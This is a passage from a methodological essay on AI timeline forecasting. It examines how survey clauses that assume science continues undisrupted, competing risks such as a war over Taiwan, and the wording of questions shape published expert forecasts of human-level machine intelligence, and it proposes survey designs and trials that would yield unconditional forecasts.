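The conversion is not worth doing for extinction. It moves the median by about half a year at most for mass death, and even that is probably an overestimate. Clancy suspects that losing 10% of humanity would not change civilisation's course permanently. If he is right, many of these catastrophes would delay HLMI without preventing it. The 2011 wording therefore hardly affects how one should read the forecast, provided that "global catastrophe" means something on this scale.

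The last two rows show how large the correction can become when the clause also excludes regional wars, depressions and regulation. They are not realistic forecasts, because they treat a delay past 2043 as if HLMI could never arrive. But those events still matter to a planner who cares about 2043, since a ten-year setback in 2035 would rule out HLMI by then as surely as extinction would. Under the wording surveys have used since 2012, the size of the correction depends mostly on how common such setbacks are and how long they last.

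## Disruptions that only delay AI, or share causes with it

The basic conversion assumes that a disruption ends AI research permanently and that its date is unrelated to AI progress. A war over Taiwan could easily violate both assumptions. Companies would eventually build new chip factories, so the war would delay HLMI rather than prevent it. Governments might also be fighting partly because AI was advancing so fast. The two assumptions cause different errors, so it helps to drop them one at a time.

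### Halts that end

*The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events* explains the illness–death model with recovery, a standard model in medical statistics for setbacks that people can recover from. A patient starts at home, may go into hospital and return home, possibly more than once, and can die in either place. For AI, the corresponding states are research under way, research halted, and HLMI reached. The simplest version assumes that HLMI cannot arrive during a halt.

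Suppose AI has the example curve's 2.89% arrival hazard, disruption has a 1% hazard, and the first disruption halts research for 20 years. Research then resumes where it stopped, with the same arrival hazard, and no second halt occurs.

HLMI can now arrive by year 30 either before any disruption, which has a 51.1% probability under the basic formula, or after a halt. The halt must begin in the first ten years for research to restart by year 30. Out of 10,000 futures, 829 have a halt that early. By year 30 they have had about five years of renewed research on average, and 116 of them have reached HLMI. Adding these 116 to the 5,114 futures that reach HLMI before any disruption gives 5,230, or 52.3%.

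For any no-disruption curve F, a constant disruption hazard d and a halt of L years, the calculation is

U(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(u) · S_D(u) du + ∫₀^(t−L) d · S_D(s) · [F(t−L) − F(s)] ds

The first term is the basic formula. In the second, s is the date the halt begins, and d · S_D(s) · ds is the chance that the first disruption happens around then. If the halt has ended by year t, there have been t − L years of research. The square bracket is therefore the chance that HLMI needs more than s years of research but no more than t − L. If t is less than L, there is no second term.

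| Years elapsed | No disruption | Disruption is permanent | Disruption lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43.9% | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| 24 | 50.0% | 45.1% | 45.3% |
| 30 | 58.0% | 51.1% | 52.3% |
| 48 | 75.0% | 62.8% | 69.0% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 71.0% | 86.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 74.3% | 100% |

The last two columns are identical for the first 20 years because no halt has ended yet. The medians are also close, at 28.0 years if the disruption is temporary and 28.8 if it is permanent. A ministry planning its workforce for 2053 can therefore use the basic formula regardless of whether civilisation would recover from a 20-year halt.

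Whether AI development recovers after a disruption matters for decisions with no deadline. A foundation that intends to operate for centuries, or a government negotiating a permanent treaty on AI, needs to know the probability that HLMI will ever exist, which is 74% if disruptions are permanent and 100% if development always recovers. Recovery also matters when deciding whether to preserve AI safety research somewhere that would survive a catastrophe. The archive would be of no use after a permanent disruption, but if disruptions last 20 years, about a quarter of all futures reach HLMI after a halt, perhaps in a country that has no AI laboratories today.

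When only some disruptions end, the second term is multiplied by the share that do. If one disruption in ten is permanent and the rest last 20 years, the chance of HLMI is 52.2% by year 30 and 97.4% in the long run.

The length of the halt matters more than its permanence for the 30-year forecast. The forecast is 52.3% with a 20-year halt, 54.9% with a ten-year halt and 56.4% with a five-year halt. If research instead has a constant 5% yearly hazard of resuming, halts still last 20 years on average, but many are much shorter, and the forecast rises from 52.3% to 53.9%. Allowing a second 20-year halt lowers the 52.3% forecast by less than 0.1 percentage points.

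The assumption that research resumes where it stopped could be wrong in either direction. A war might kill researchers and destroy the factories that make chipmaking equipment, leaving the hazard lower after the halt than before. Or other sciences might continue during the halt, so that AI researchers return to better tools.

### How long would a war delay AI?

Published estimates of the delay from a war over Taiwan vary widely. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, and a prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

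The delay model shows how much depends on this. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, which over 20 years corresponds to a hazard of about 2.6% a year. Treating each delay as a complete halt gives these chances of HLMI by 2043 on the example curve:

| Effect of a severe war | HLMI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| No effect | 43.9% |
| Halt of 20 months | 42.8% |
| Halt of 15 years | 36.0% |
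| Permanent end to research | 35.2% |

So a 40% chance of war lowers the forecast by about one percentage point or about eight, depending on which estimate of the delay is right. Multiplying 43.9% by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 70% chance that war causes no derailment gives 30.7%, which is lower than the forecast would be if every such war ended AI research forever. That is too low for this curve, because their 70% assumes that AGI would arrive close to the deadline.

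Even the 20-month case probably overstates the immediate effect, because laboratories would keep the chips they already had. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that even a bloodless invasion would stop Taiwan's factories. They quote TSMC's chairman, who said the factories would be "not operable" after an invasion because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. They expect production to move to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad, but say this would take years, because those plants have no spare capacity and engineers must adapt each chip design to a new process.

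### Why AI progress and disruption might be linked

The basic formula also assumes that the risk of disruption is the same whether AI progress is fast or slow. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reject this assumption, so they raised their estimate of the risk of war. They started with guesses of about 30% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war, then settled on 40% for any severe war. The adjustment for AI therefore added at most ten percentage points.

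*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also warns that the race towards AGI could raise the risk of military conflict between the United States and China. Among other things, it recommends that American officials run an exercise to test when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Such an intervention would be a disruption that happens only because AI progress is fast.

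Burdette and Demelash (2025) are less worried. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they conclude that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. A war to preserve a monopoly begins after AGI exists, so it can't prevent the first AGI. It could still delay HLMI, because AGI in their sense only needs to match people across a broad range of tasks, which is less than HLMI requires.

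The link is easier to see in biology. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the biosecurity survey described earlier. Experts expected a higher risk of human-caused epidemics once AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and most did not expect AI to do this before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, and the non-profit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so by April 2025. Faster AI progress than expected had therefore brought the higher risk forward too. Safeguards could weaken this link. In a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they lowered the median forecast of the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

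Some risks rise with AI progress, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect natural pandemics to become less dangerous as AGI approaches, because AI would help people develop countermeasures.

Disruption and slow AI progress can also share a cause, because instability may slow AI development even before anything halts it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that the mere threat of war could discourage investment in Taiwan's chip factories. A distant conflict can also hurt chipmakers. Qatar supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers need, and it stopped production in March 2026 because of the Iran war, according to CBS News' *It's not just oil*. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. A shortage like this might slow AI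 without halting it, and a world with many such conflicts probably also has a higher risk of a war that does halt it.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China could well attack Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government takes AGI seriously. If so, the date of the war would be weak evidence of how fast AI would otherwise have advanced, and forecasters could treat the two as roughly independent.

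### An example with two speeds

A small example shows how much the link can matter. Suppose that half of all futures have an arrival hazard of 6% and the other half 2%. Half also have a disruption hazard of 3%, and the rest face no disruption. Disruptions are permanent again. For fast progress with disruption risk, the constant-hazard formula gives

(0.06/0.09) × (1 − e^(−0.09 × 30)) = 62.2%

by year 30. The four possible combinations are:

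| Arrival hazard | No disruption risk | 3% disruption hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 83.5% | 62.2% |
| 2% | 45.1% | 31.1% |

If only the fast futures face disruption, half of all futures have a 62.2% chance of HLMI and half have a 45.1% chance, which averages 53.7%. If only the slow futures face it, the chances for the two halves are 83.5% and 31.1%, which average 57.3%. If speed and risk are unrelated, all four combinations are equally common, and the average is 55.5%.

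Yet the separate curves are the same in all three cases. The no-disruption curve reaches 64.3% by year 30, and the chance that a disruption would strike by then is 29.7%. An analyst who knows only these curves and applies the basic formula gets 55.5% every time.

Over 30 years, disruption risk costs more when it falls on fast futures, because it takes 21 points from their chance of HLMI and only 14 from that of slow futures. In the long run the order reverses:

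| Disruption goes with | HLMI by year 30 | Median | HLMI ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 53.7% | 25.6 years | 83.3% |
| Neither | 55.5% | 23.7 years | 76.7% |
| Slow progress | 57.3% | 22.0 years | 70.0% |

Fast progress avoids most of the disruption risk because HLMI arrives early, while slow progress leaves decades in which a disruption could occur. The two linked cases give the same probability at about 57 years, so which one is more pessimistic depends on the date a planner cares about.

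Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated their disruption probabilities for a world on track to AGI, so those probabilities apply only to futures where AI develops quickly. Applying them to slower futures as well would exaggerate the overall risk.

### The removal and survival readings come apart

When the dates were independent, a respondent could imagine a world without disruptions (the removal reading) or consider only futures that had escaped them (the survival reading) and give the same answer. The answers differ when disruption is correlated with the speed of progress. On the removal reading, the chance of HLMI by year 30 is 64.3% in all three cases. On the survival reading, it is 56.2% if disruption is more likely when progress is fast and 72.4% if it is more likely when progress is slow.

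The survival figure changes because the futures without a disruption are no longer typical. If only fast futures face disruption, 41% of them get through 30 years without one, while all the slow futures do. Slow futures then make up 71% of the undisrupted group and lower its chance of HLMI. *Causal Multistate Models to Evaluate Treatment Delay* gives the corresponding rule for patients. A curve calculated from observed hazards describes a world without the competing event only if the events are independent after accounting for patients' characteristics.

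A respondent who uses the removal reading also has to decide how much to remove, because the disruption clause doesn't specify it. Suppose that international instability causes both the disruptions and the slow progress. If she removes the wars but leaves the instability, her answer for year 30 is 64.3%. If she removes the instability too, progress is fast in every future and her answer is 83.5%.

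### Why data cannot settle the correlation

Even data from many worlds would not show whether disruption tends to accompany fast or slow AI progress if they recorded only which came first, disruption or AI, and when. Tsiatis (1975) proved this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* for animals exposed to several causes of death. For any pattern of first events, there is a model in which the dates of the events are independent and which produces exactly the same pattern. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if one cause were removed.

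Tsiatis gave an example in which animals face two linked causes of death. If only the first cause existed, 36.8% of the animals would survive to age 10 (in arbitrary units). Someone who knew only when each animal died and from which cause, and who assumed the causes were independent, would calculate 13.5% with the weaker of the two links Tsiatis considered and 0.2% with the stronger.

Forecasters start from the two separate curves instead of a record of first events. *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (2013) explains that these curves don't identify the joint distribution of the dates either, even when both are fully known. Researchers can get further by assuming that the link between the dates has one of several common mathematical forms, but then they have to judge which form is right, and for HLMI there will be only one first event to observe.

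Without any such judgement, the possible range is too wide to be useful. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) calls the limits in the medical problem "wide and uninformative", and the forecasting problem is similar. For the example curve with a 1% disruption hazard, the unconditional chance of HLMI by year 30 could be anything from 32.0% to 58.0%. It is 32.0% if every disruption due in those 30 years strikes just before HLMI would have arrived, and 58.0% if HLMI always comes first. Few people would believe either case, so an analyst has to choose a narrower set of cases and defend it.

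### Reporting a range

Describing a few scenarios is easier than estimating a correlation. An analyst can give each scenario its own arrival curve, disruption hazard and length of halt, convert each separately, and average the results, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. This requires AI's arrival and disruption to be independent only within each scenario. To test how much the correlation matters, she can shift disruption risk between scenarios while keeping the overall no-disruption curve and the overall chance of disruption fixed. If those change too, the range of results will also reflect other disagreements.

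In the two-speed example, replacing permanent disruptions with a single 20-year halt raises the three figures for year 30 to 56.4%, 57.4% and 58.5%. With 2023 as the starting year, she could report:

- **If no disruption occurs:** 64% chance of HLMI by 2053.
- **With disruption allowed:** 55% by 2053 if disruptions are permanent and unrelated to AI progress. The range is 54% (permanent, and only in fast futures) to 58% (20-year halts, and only in slow futures).
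- **At any date:** 70% to 100%, depending mainly on whether research would recover.

Each end of the range needs its assumptions stated beside it, because a reader who thinks AI progress makes war more likely should use one end, not the middle. The range leaves out uncertainty about the no-disruption curve, which may well be larger, so it is not a confidence interval. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* asks only that forecasters who leave out shocks such as war clearly say so and ideally estimate how likely the shocks are. Giving the first line with the disruption probability, 30% over 30 years in this example, would do that.

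When disruptions are rare, a single figure for the disruption hazard is enough. If the threatened futures in the example have a hazard of 0.3% a year instead of 3%, the average hazard is 0.15% a year, close to the forecasts of non-AI catastrophes in the previous section. The chance of HLMI by year 30 is then 63.0% if disruption goes with fast progress and 63.4% if it goes with slow progress.

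## Do respondents apply the condition?

Every conversion so far depends on respondents having followed the disruption clause. Suppose three AI researchers answer the HLMI question. One reads the clause, thinks about the risk of war and deliberately leaves it out. Another skims past the clause but doesn't think about war, so she leaves it out too. The third also skims past the clause, but worries about war and gives a later date as a result. An analyst can convert the first two answers with the formula. The third answer already allows for disruption, so converting it would count the risk twice.

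Skimming the clause therefore distorts forecasts only if the people who skim it expect disruptions and let them affect their dates. Whether respondents consider disruptions also matters for a question without a clause, such as the one about the full automation of labor (FAOL). If respondents never think about war, their FAOL forecast is in effect a no-disruption curve, and a planner who reads it as unconditional will expect full automation too early.

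### The gap between tasks and occupations

The AI Impacts surveys come closest to testing whether respondents apply the condition. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to either the HLMI question, which has the clause, or the questions about occupations, which don't. The two groups should have similar views on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

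In 2023, the median forecast was 2047 among the 1,714 people who answered about HLMI and 2116 among the 774 who answered about FAOL, a gap of 69 years. By definition, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too.

In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues write that respondents "expecting major disruption to scientific progress" could conceivably explain the gap. If so, the HLMI group set disruptions aside as instructed, while the FAOL group allowed for them. In the 2025 journal version, Grace and colleagues still name the clause as one of the differences between the questions that may have mattered substantially, but they don't mention respondents expecting disruption.

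The conversion formula can show how much disruption the explanation needs. The table gives the disruption hazard that would delay the median HLMI date to the FAOL date, assuming that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, that HLMI has a constant hazard matching its median, and that disruptions are permanent and independent of AI progress.

| Survey | HLMI median | FAOL median | HLMI hazard | Disruption hazard needed | Chance of disruption by the FAOL median |
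|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 1.54% | 1.46% | 83% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 1.82% | 1.80% | 92% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 2.89% | 2.86% | 93% |

For the 2023 survey, respondents would have to think a disruption was 93% likely within 93 years. The survey's own HLMI curve rises more slowly after 2047 than the example curve. Using its four published points lowers the required hazard to about 2.3% a year, which still means an 88% chance of disruption over the same period.

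With AI-caused catastrophes removed, published forecasts of catastrophe imply a hazard of roughly 0.1% a year, which would account for less than half a year of the 69-year gap. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates for wars, pandemics and depressions would be high enough to explain the gap if those events stopped AI permanently, but most would only delay it. A temporary halt can't move the median by more than its own length, so to explain the gap this way, respondents would have to expect halts adding up to about 70 years.

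### Early dates

The early part of the forecast is a harder test, because disruptions have had little time to happen. In 2023 the HLMI forecast reached 10% in 2027, and the FAOL forecast reached 10% in 2037. A disruption hazard of 2.86% a year delays the example curve's 10% date by less than three months. A ten-year delay would require a hazard of about 25% a year, which would leave FAOL with only a 10% chance of ever arriving. So no constant disruption hazard can explain the gaps in both the 10% dates and the medians.

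The original answers point the same way, and they don't depend on the curves that the survey team fitted. Adamczewski tabulates them for 2023:

| Answer | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance within 10 years | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Average chance within 20 years | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| Median number of years to a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Median number of years to a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median number of years to a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

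On average, respondents thought FAOL only a third as likely as HLMI within ten years. To explain this, disruption would have to prevent two-thirds of the arrivals expected in the first decade. If the HLMI hazard is constant, this requires a disruption hazard of about 30% a year, or a 95% chance of disruption within the decade. The required chance is lowest, at 67%, if all those arrivals would have come at the very end of the decade, when disruption has had the most time to occur. Even Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose estimates were unusually high, put the chance of derailment at only 62% over two decades.

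(The 67% assumes that disruption is unrelated to AI progress. If disruptions struck only the futures in which HLMI was about to arrive, a chance of about 12% would be enough. But then almost every route to HLMI within ten years that failed would have to fail because of a disaster timed to stop it.)

The last row also counts against the explanation, but for a different reason. At least half of those who answered in this format gave FAOL a 90% chance within 100 years. That leaves at most 10% for everything that could prevent it, including war, regulation and the difficulty of automating jobs such as plumbing. These respondents can't have thought that a disruption would probably end AI research before FAOL arrived.

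Half of the respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the chance of FAOL within ten years at exactly zero. The median answer for HLMI was 10%. Allowing for disruption could lower 10% to zero only if disruption were certain, although some respondents probably rounded a small number down to zero.

### What else differed between the questions

Most of the gap must have another cause. Grace and colleagues suggest several, including the order of the questions. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. The most common suggestions were computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will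 naturally give a late date for automating all of them. Respondents see "every task" in the HLMI definition, but they aren't asked to look for the hardest one.

Respondents may also have read "task" more narrowly than "occupation". While testing the questions, Grace and colleagues got the impression that people might include physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks. If so, the FAOL forecasts included the time needed to develop robots with human dexterity, and many HLMI forecasts didn't. A researcher can easily imagine software passing every medical exam decades before a machine can perform surgery.

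Respondents may also have confused feasibility with adoption. Both questions told them to consider only feasibility, but "full automation of labor" suggests an economy in which nobody has a job. Anyone who pictured that would add years for laws, unions, investment and customers who prefer to deal with people. Respondents who overlooked the feasibility instruction in this way may have overlooked the disruption clause too.

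The surveys can't show how much each of these differences contributed, because they always occurred together. AI Impacts has published the anonymised 2023 responses, so researchers could check, for example, whether people who named especially difficult occupations gave later FAOL dates. But they couldn't isolate the effect of the clause, because everyone who answered about HLMI saw it and nobody who answered about FAOL did.

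Researchers have sometimes treated questions with and without the clause as equivalent. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues listed the occupation questions as another framing of the HLMI question. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the jobs question as "worded to be logically equivalent" to the HLMI question, while reporting medians of 45 years for HLMI and 120 for all jobs. The two questions are not equivalent, because only one asks for a conditional forecast, but the clause probably accounts for very little of the 75-year gap between the medians.

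The 2019 survey supports this. Zhang and colleagues dropped the clause for new respondents and gave them an easier milestone, yet the median stayed about the same as in 2016. If dropping the clause could add 70 years, the easier milestone would have had to shorten forecasts by nearly as much.

Grace and colleagues also estimated less directly when AI would reach human level. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues report that projecting this progress forward at a constant rate gives a median of 19 years. This projection leaves out future disruptions unless similar ones occurred in the period it is based on. The result is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL, though it concerns separate areas of AI and not every human task.

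Changing the answer format can also move a forecast by many years, even when the clause stays the same. Grace and colleagues assigned two answer formats at random, and both groups saw the clause, but their HLMI medians were 17 and 34 years. The formula converts any delay into a disruption hazard, whatever the cause. An analyst who mistook this difference for the effect of disruption would therefore calculate a hazard of 3.4% a year, which is higher than the hazard needed to explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

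Respondents may still have followed the clause, since the 69-year gap doesn't show whether they did. If they followed it perfectly and expected disruptions at a rate of 0.1% a year, removing it would move their median by about five months, which is too small a change to detect in a gap that large.

### Do small changes in wording register?

Elsewhere in the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned narrower changes in wording. Each respondent got one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power:

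| Cause in the question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Adding a time limit can only lower the correct answer or leave it unchanged. Here the mean fell by 1.8 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. People may still have noticed the limit but thought that any such disaster would happen this century.

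The third question is more revealing because its answer should not be higher than the answer to the first. If people's inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused it. Yet the mean answer to the third question was about three points higher, a difference too large to put down to chance. In 2022, the means were 20.5% for the third question and 15.7% for the first. Respondents seem to have reacted to a vivid description of how things could go wrong without noticing that it covered fewer cases.

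A disruption clause could similarly have the opposite of its intended effect, because it mentions the disruptions that respondents are supposed to leave out. Someone who had not been thinking about war might give a later date after reading it. Whether this happens is an open question.

The data also contain more basic errors. In 2023, 196 participants, about 7% of the total, gave probabilities that fell over time. Such an answer might give a milestone a 40% chance of happening within ten years and a 30% chance within 20, which is impossible. Seven of these participants gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so they had probably divided the future into periods and estimated the chance for each. Grace and colleagues could remove these answers because the mistake was visible, but an answer from someone who overlooked the disruption clause looks normal.

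### Forecasts that assume AGI

Forecasters do respond to a condition when it is the main point of the question. After the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance of human extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arose by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transform the world as profoundly. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's tournament forecasts of extinction caused by AI:

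| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament forecast, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| Assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The 78 superforecasters more than quadrupled their median, and the 20 or so experts tripled theirs. Both groups evidently noticed the assumption and adjusted their forecasts in a sensible direction.

Moving the forecast in the right direction isn't enough, because correct conditioning also limits how far it can rise. The probability that extinction and AGI both happen can't exceed the probability of extinction, so the forecast of extinction given AGI can't exceed the probability of extinction divided by the probability of AGI. A forecaster who gives extinction a 0.225% chance and AGI by 2070 a 13% chance can therefore raise her conditional forecast to 1.7% at most. If she gives AGI a 43% chance, the limit is 0.5%.

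Hadshar reports in a companion summary that the superforecasters' median for AGI by 2070 was 13% in the survey after the tournament, which makes the 1% answer possible. But in the tournament itself, the same people gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050, and a 75% chance by 2100. A straight line between those two points gives about 43% by 2070, and at that figure the 1% answer is twice the highest possible value.

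The two definitions of AGI differ, which may account for much of the gap between 13% and 43%. Medians also don't have to obey the rules of probability, even when every individual's forecasts do. And the forecasts come from two different occasions. Participants competed for prizes and argued with teammates in the tournament, but not in the later survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that survey, and the two sets of questions described extinction slightly differently. Some of the rise may therefore be unrelated to the assumption about AGI.

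Even if respondents conditioned perfectly on AGI, that would be little evidence that they apply the disruption clause. AGI by 2070 is the subject of the question, so nobody can answer without thinking about it, whereas the clause is a background assumption in a question about something else. To apply it, a respondent has to work out whether, and by how much, disruption influenced her date. One team in the tournament did raise the matter when forecasting AI, noting that wars might halt progress and that an arms race might speed it up. Most people filling in a 15-minute questionnaire probably don't consider this.

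Some people reject an assumption altogether. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that some of them told respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Few people seem to refuse once they have begun. According to AI Impacts, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page, though they may have done so without accepting every assumption.

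### Experiments on instructions and assumptions

Psychologists and survey researchers have studied these problems in other settings. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) tested whether people read instructions by telling them, within a block of text, to ignore the question below and click on the title of the page. In the first experiment, 46% of participants answered the question anyway. They were students, and the researchers had made the instruction easy to miss, so 46% is too high an estimate of how many respondents would miss a clause printed just above the answer boxes. The experiment still shows that an ordinary-looking answer is poor evidence that someone has read the instructions.

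People who read an assumption carefully may also assume more than the researcher intended. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) studied survey experiments about an imaginary country. When the description called the country a democracy, respondents changed their beliefs about where it was. Encouraging them to think about the scenario in the abstract did not solve the problem. Spelling out background details helped with those details and closely related ones, but not with others.

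Similarly, a respondent who assumes that science continues undisrupted may also picture a richer, more cooperative world with generous research budgets and open trade in chips. She would then give an earlier HLMI date than if she had removed only the disruptions. The experiments on democracies suggest that a general reminder to change nothing else wouldn't prevent this, and that the clause would have to say what to assume about research budgets and the chip trade.

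Respondents can also replace the researcher's scenario with one they find more believable. Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson (2011) call this "scenario adjustment" and examined it in a survey about how much people would pay for programmes that reduce health risks. Some respondents assumed the programme would work differently for them than described. The researchers asked follow-up questions about these assumptions and then corrected their estimates statistically. A timeline survey could similarly ask respondents which events they had left out of their forecasts.

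### A trial that would settle it

No published trial appears to have randomised the disruption clause itself, but one would be easy to add to an existing survey. A random half of the people who get the HLMI question would see the clause, and the definition, answer format and preceding questions would be the same for everyone.

The number of people a trial needs depends on how much disruption they expect. If they apply the clause correctly and their views match the example curve with a 1% disruption hazard, their average probability of HLMI within 40 years would be 68.5% with the clause and 58.6% without it. In Adamczewski's table of the 2023 answers to the 40-year question, the middle 70% range from 10% to 95%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. With that spread, a trial would need about 260 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference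 at the usual 5% significance level. The 2023 survey had enough HLMI respondents for this, even though only half of them gave probabilities for fixed years.

If respondents expect a hazard of only 0.1%, the difference shrinks to about one percentage point, and the trial needs about 21,000 people in each group. AI Impacts emailed fewer researchers than that in 2023, and 2,778 responded. So a trial of realistic size could easily find no difference, and it would then be unclear whether respondents had ignored the clause or had followed it but thought disruptions too rare to matter.

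Two more questions would help to tell these apart. After giving their HLMI forecasts, all respondents would estimate the chance of a major disruption within the same 10, 20 and 40 years, and say which kinds of event they had allowed for. These questions have to come last because they would remind people of disruption. The researchers could then use the formula to predict how much each respondent's forecast should depend on the clause. The disruption estimate should affect the HLMI forecast less among people who see the clause than among people who don't.

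The comparison between the two groups is needed because people who expect rapid AI progress may also be especially worried about wars and catastrophes, which would make a simple correlation between the two forecasts misleading. Random assignment makes that link about equally strong in both groups, so any remaining difference between them can be attributed to the clause.

The other addition is a third group that is told to assume something obviously relevant, such as a war that halts all AI research for ten years, starting five years from now. If research then resumes where it stopped, the example curve's chance of HLMI within 20 years falls from 43.9% to 25.1%. About 75 people per group would be enough to detect a change of that size. If the assumption hardly changed this group's answers, the researchers would have good reason to think that respondents don't work through background assumptions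 at all. If it changed them by roughly the right amount but the ordinary clause had no effect, the more likely explanation would be that people don't expect much disruption.

A smaller version of the trial would show each person both forms of the HLMI question and compare her two answers. It would need fewer people because differences between them would not affect the comparison. But anyone who sees the two forms one after the other will notice what has changed, and may adjust her answer because the researchers seem to expect it. The trial would therefore show whether people can apply the clause when someone draws their attention to it, but not whether they do so in an ordinary survey.

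### The condition in news reports and citations

Most readers never see the condition that science continues undisrupted, however carefully respondents apply it. VentureBeat left it out of the sentence reporting that those polled in 2023 "predicted a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047". When the journal version came out in 2025, PYMNTS also left it out of its headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

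Researchers as well as journalists omit the condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives the 50% probability by 2047 as a plain forecast, although it later warns about the effects of question wording. Researchers also omit the condition when they report their own results. Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire told respondents to assume no major disruption, but the abstract of their survey puts the median respondent's date for even odds of HLMI between about 2040 and 2050 without stating any condition.

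Reports on other kinds of survey also leave out wording from the original question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of the scenario, which is a different quantity. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23% even though nobody expected "rapid" to be the majority view. After a reader pointed out the mistake, the institute restored the original wording in the report.

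Reports of the AI Impacts survey often leave out the FAOL date, which is a more important omission than the disruption clause. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2024 preprint and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. If the clause covers only catastrophes, accounting for it would shift the 2047 HLMI date by about half a year, whereas the FAOL date is 69 years later.

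## Questions that yield an unconditional forecast

To convert a no-disruption curve, an analyst has to supply disruption probabilities and guess how respondents read the clause. She can avoid both if the survey team uses a different kind of question. Four designs are available:

| Design | What respondents estimate | What an analyst can compute | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part | The chance of AI by a distant date, then its timing if it arrives by then | The unconditional arrival curve up to that date | People quote the second answer alone |
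| Which comes first | The chances of AI first, disruption first and neither by a date | The unconditional chance for that date and the part disruption plays | It misses AI that arrives after a temporary disruption |
| Conditional pair | The chance of AI by a date with a disruption, and without one | The unconditional chance, given the chance of a disruption | One of the two answers never gets tested |
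| Plain | The chance of AI by a date, all things considered | Nothing more is needed | Nobody can tell whether respondents considered disruption |

### Two-part questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a two-part forecast from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute's regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In April and May 2026, panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then estimated when this would happen if it did.

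AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. This definition is easier to meet than the AI Impacts surveys' definition of HLMI, which includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

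The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. If it happened, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These later figures form an arrival-conditional curve, and one multiplication makes it unconditional:

P(AGI by t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by t given AGI before 2100)

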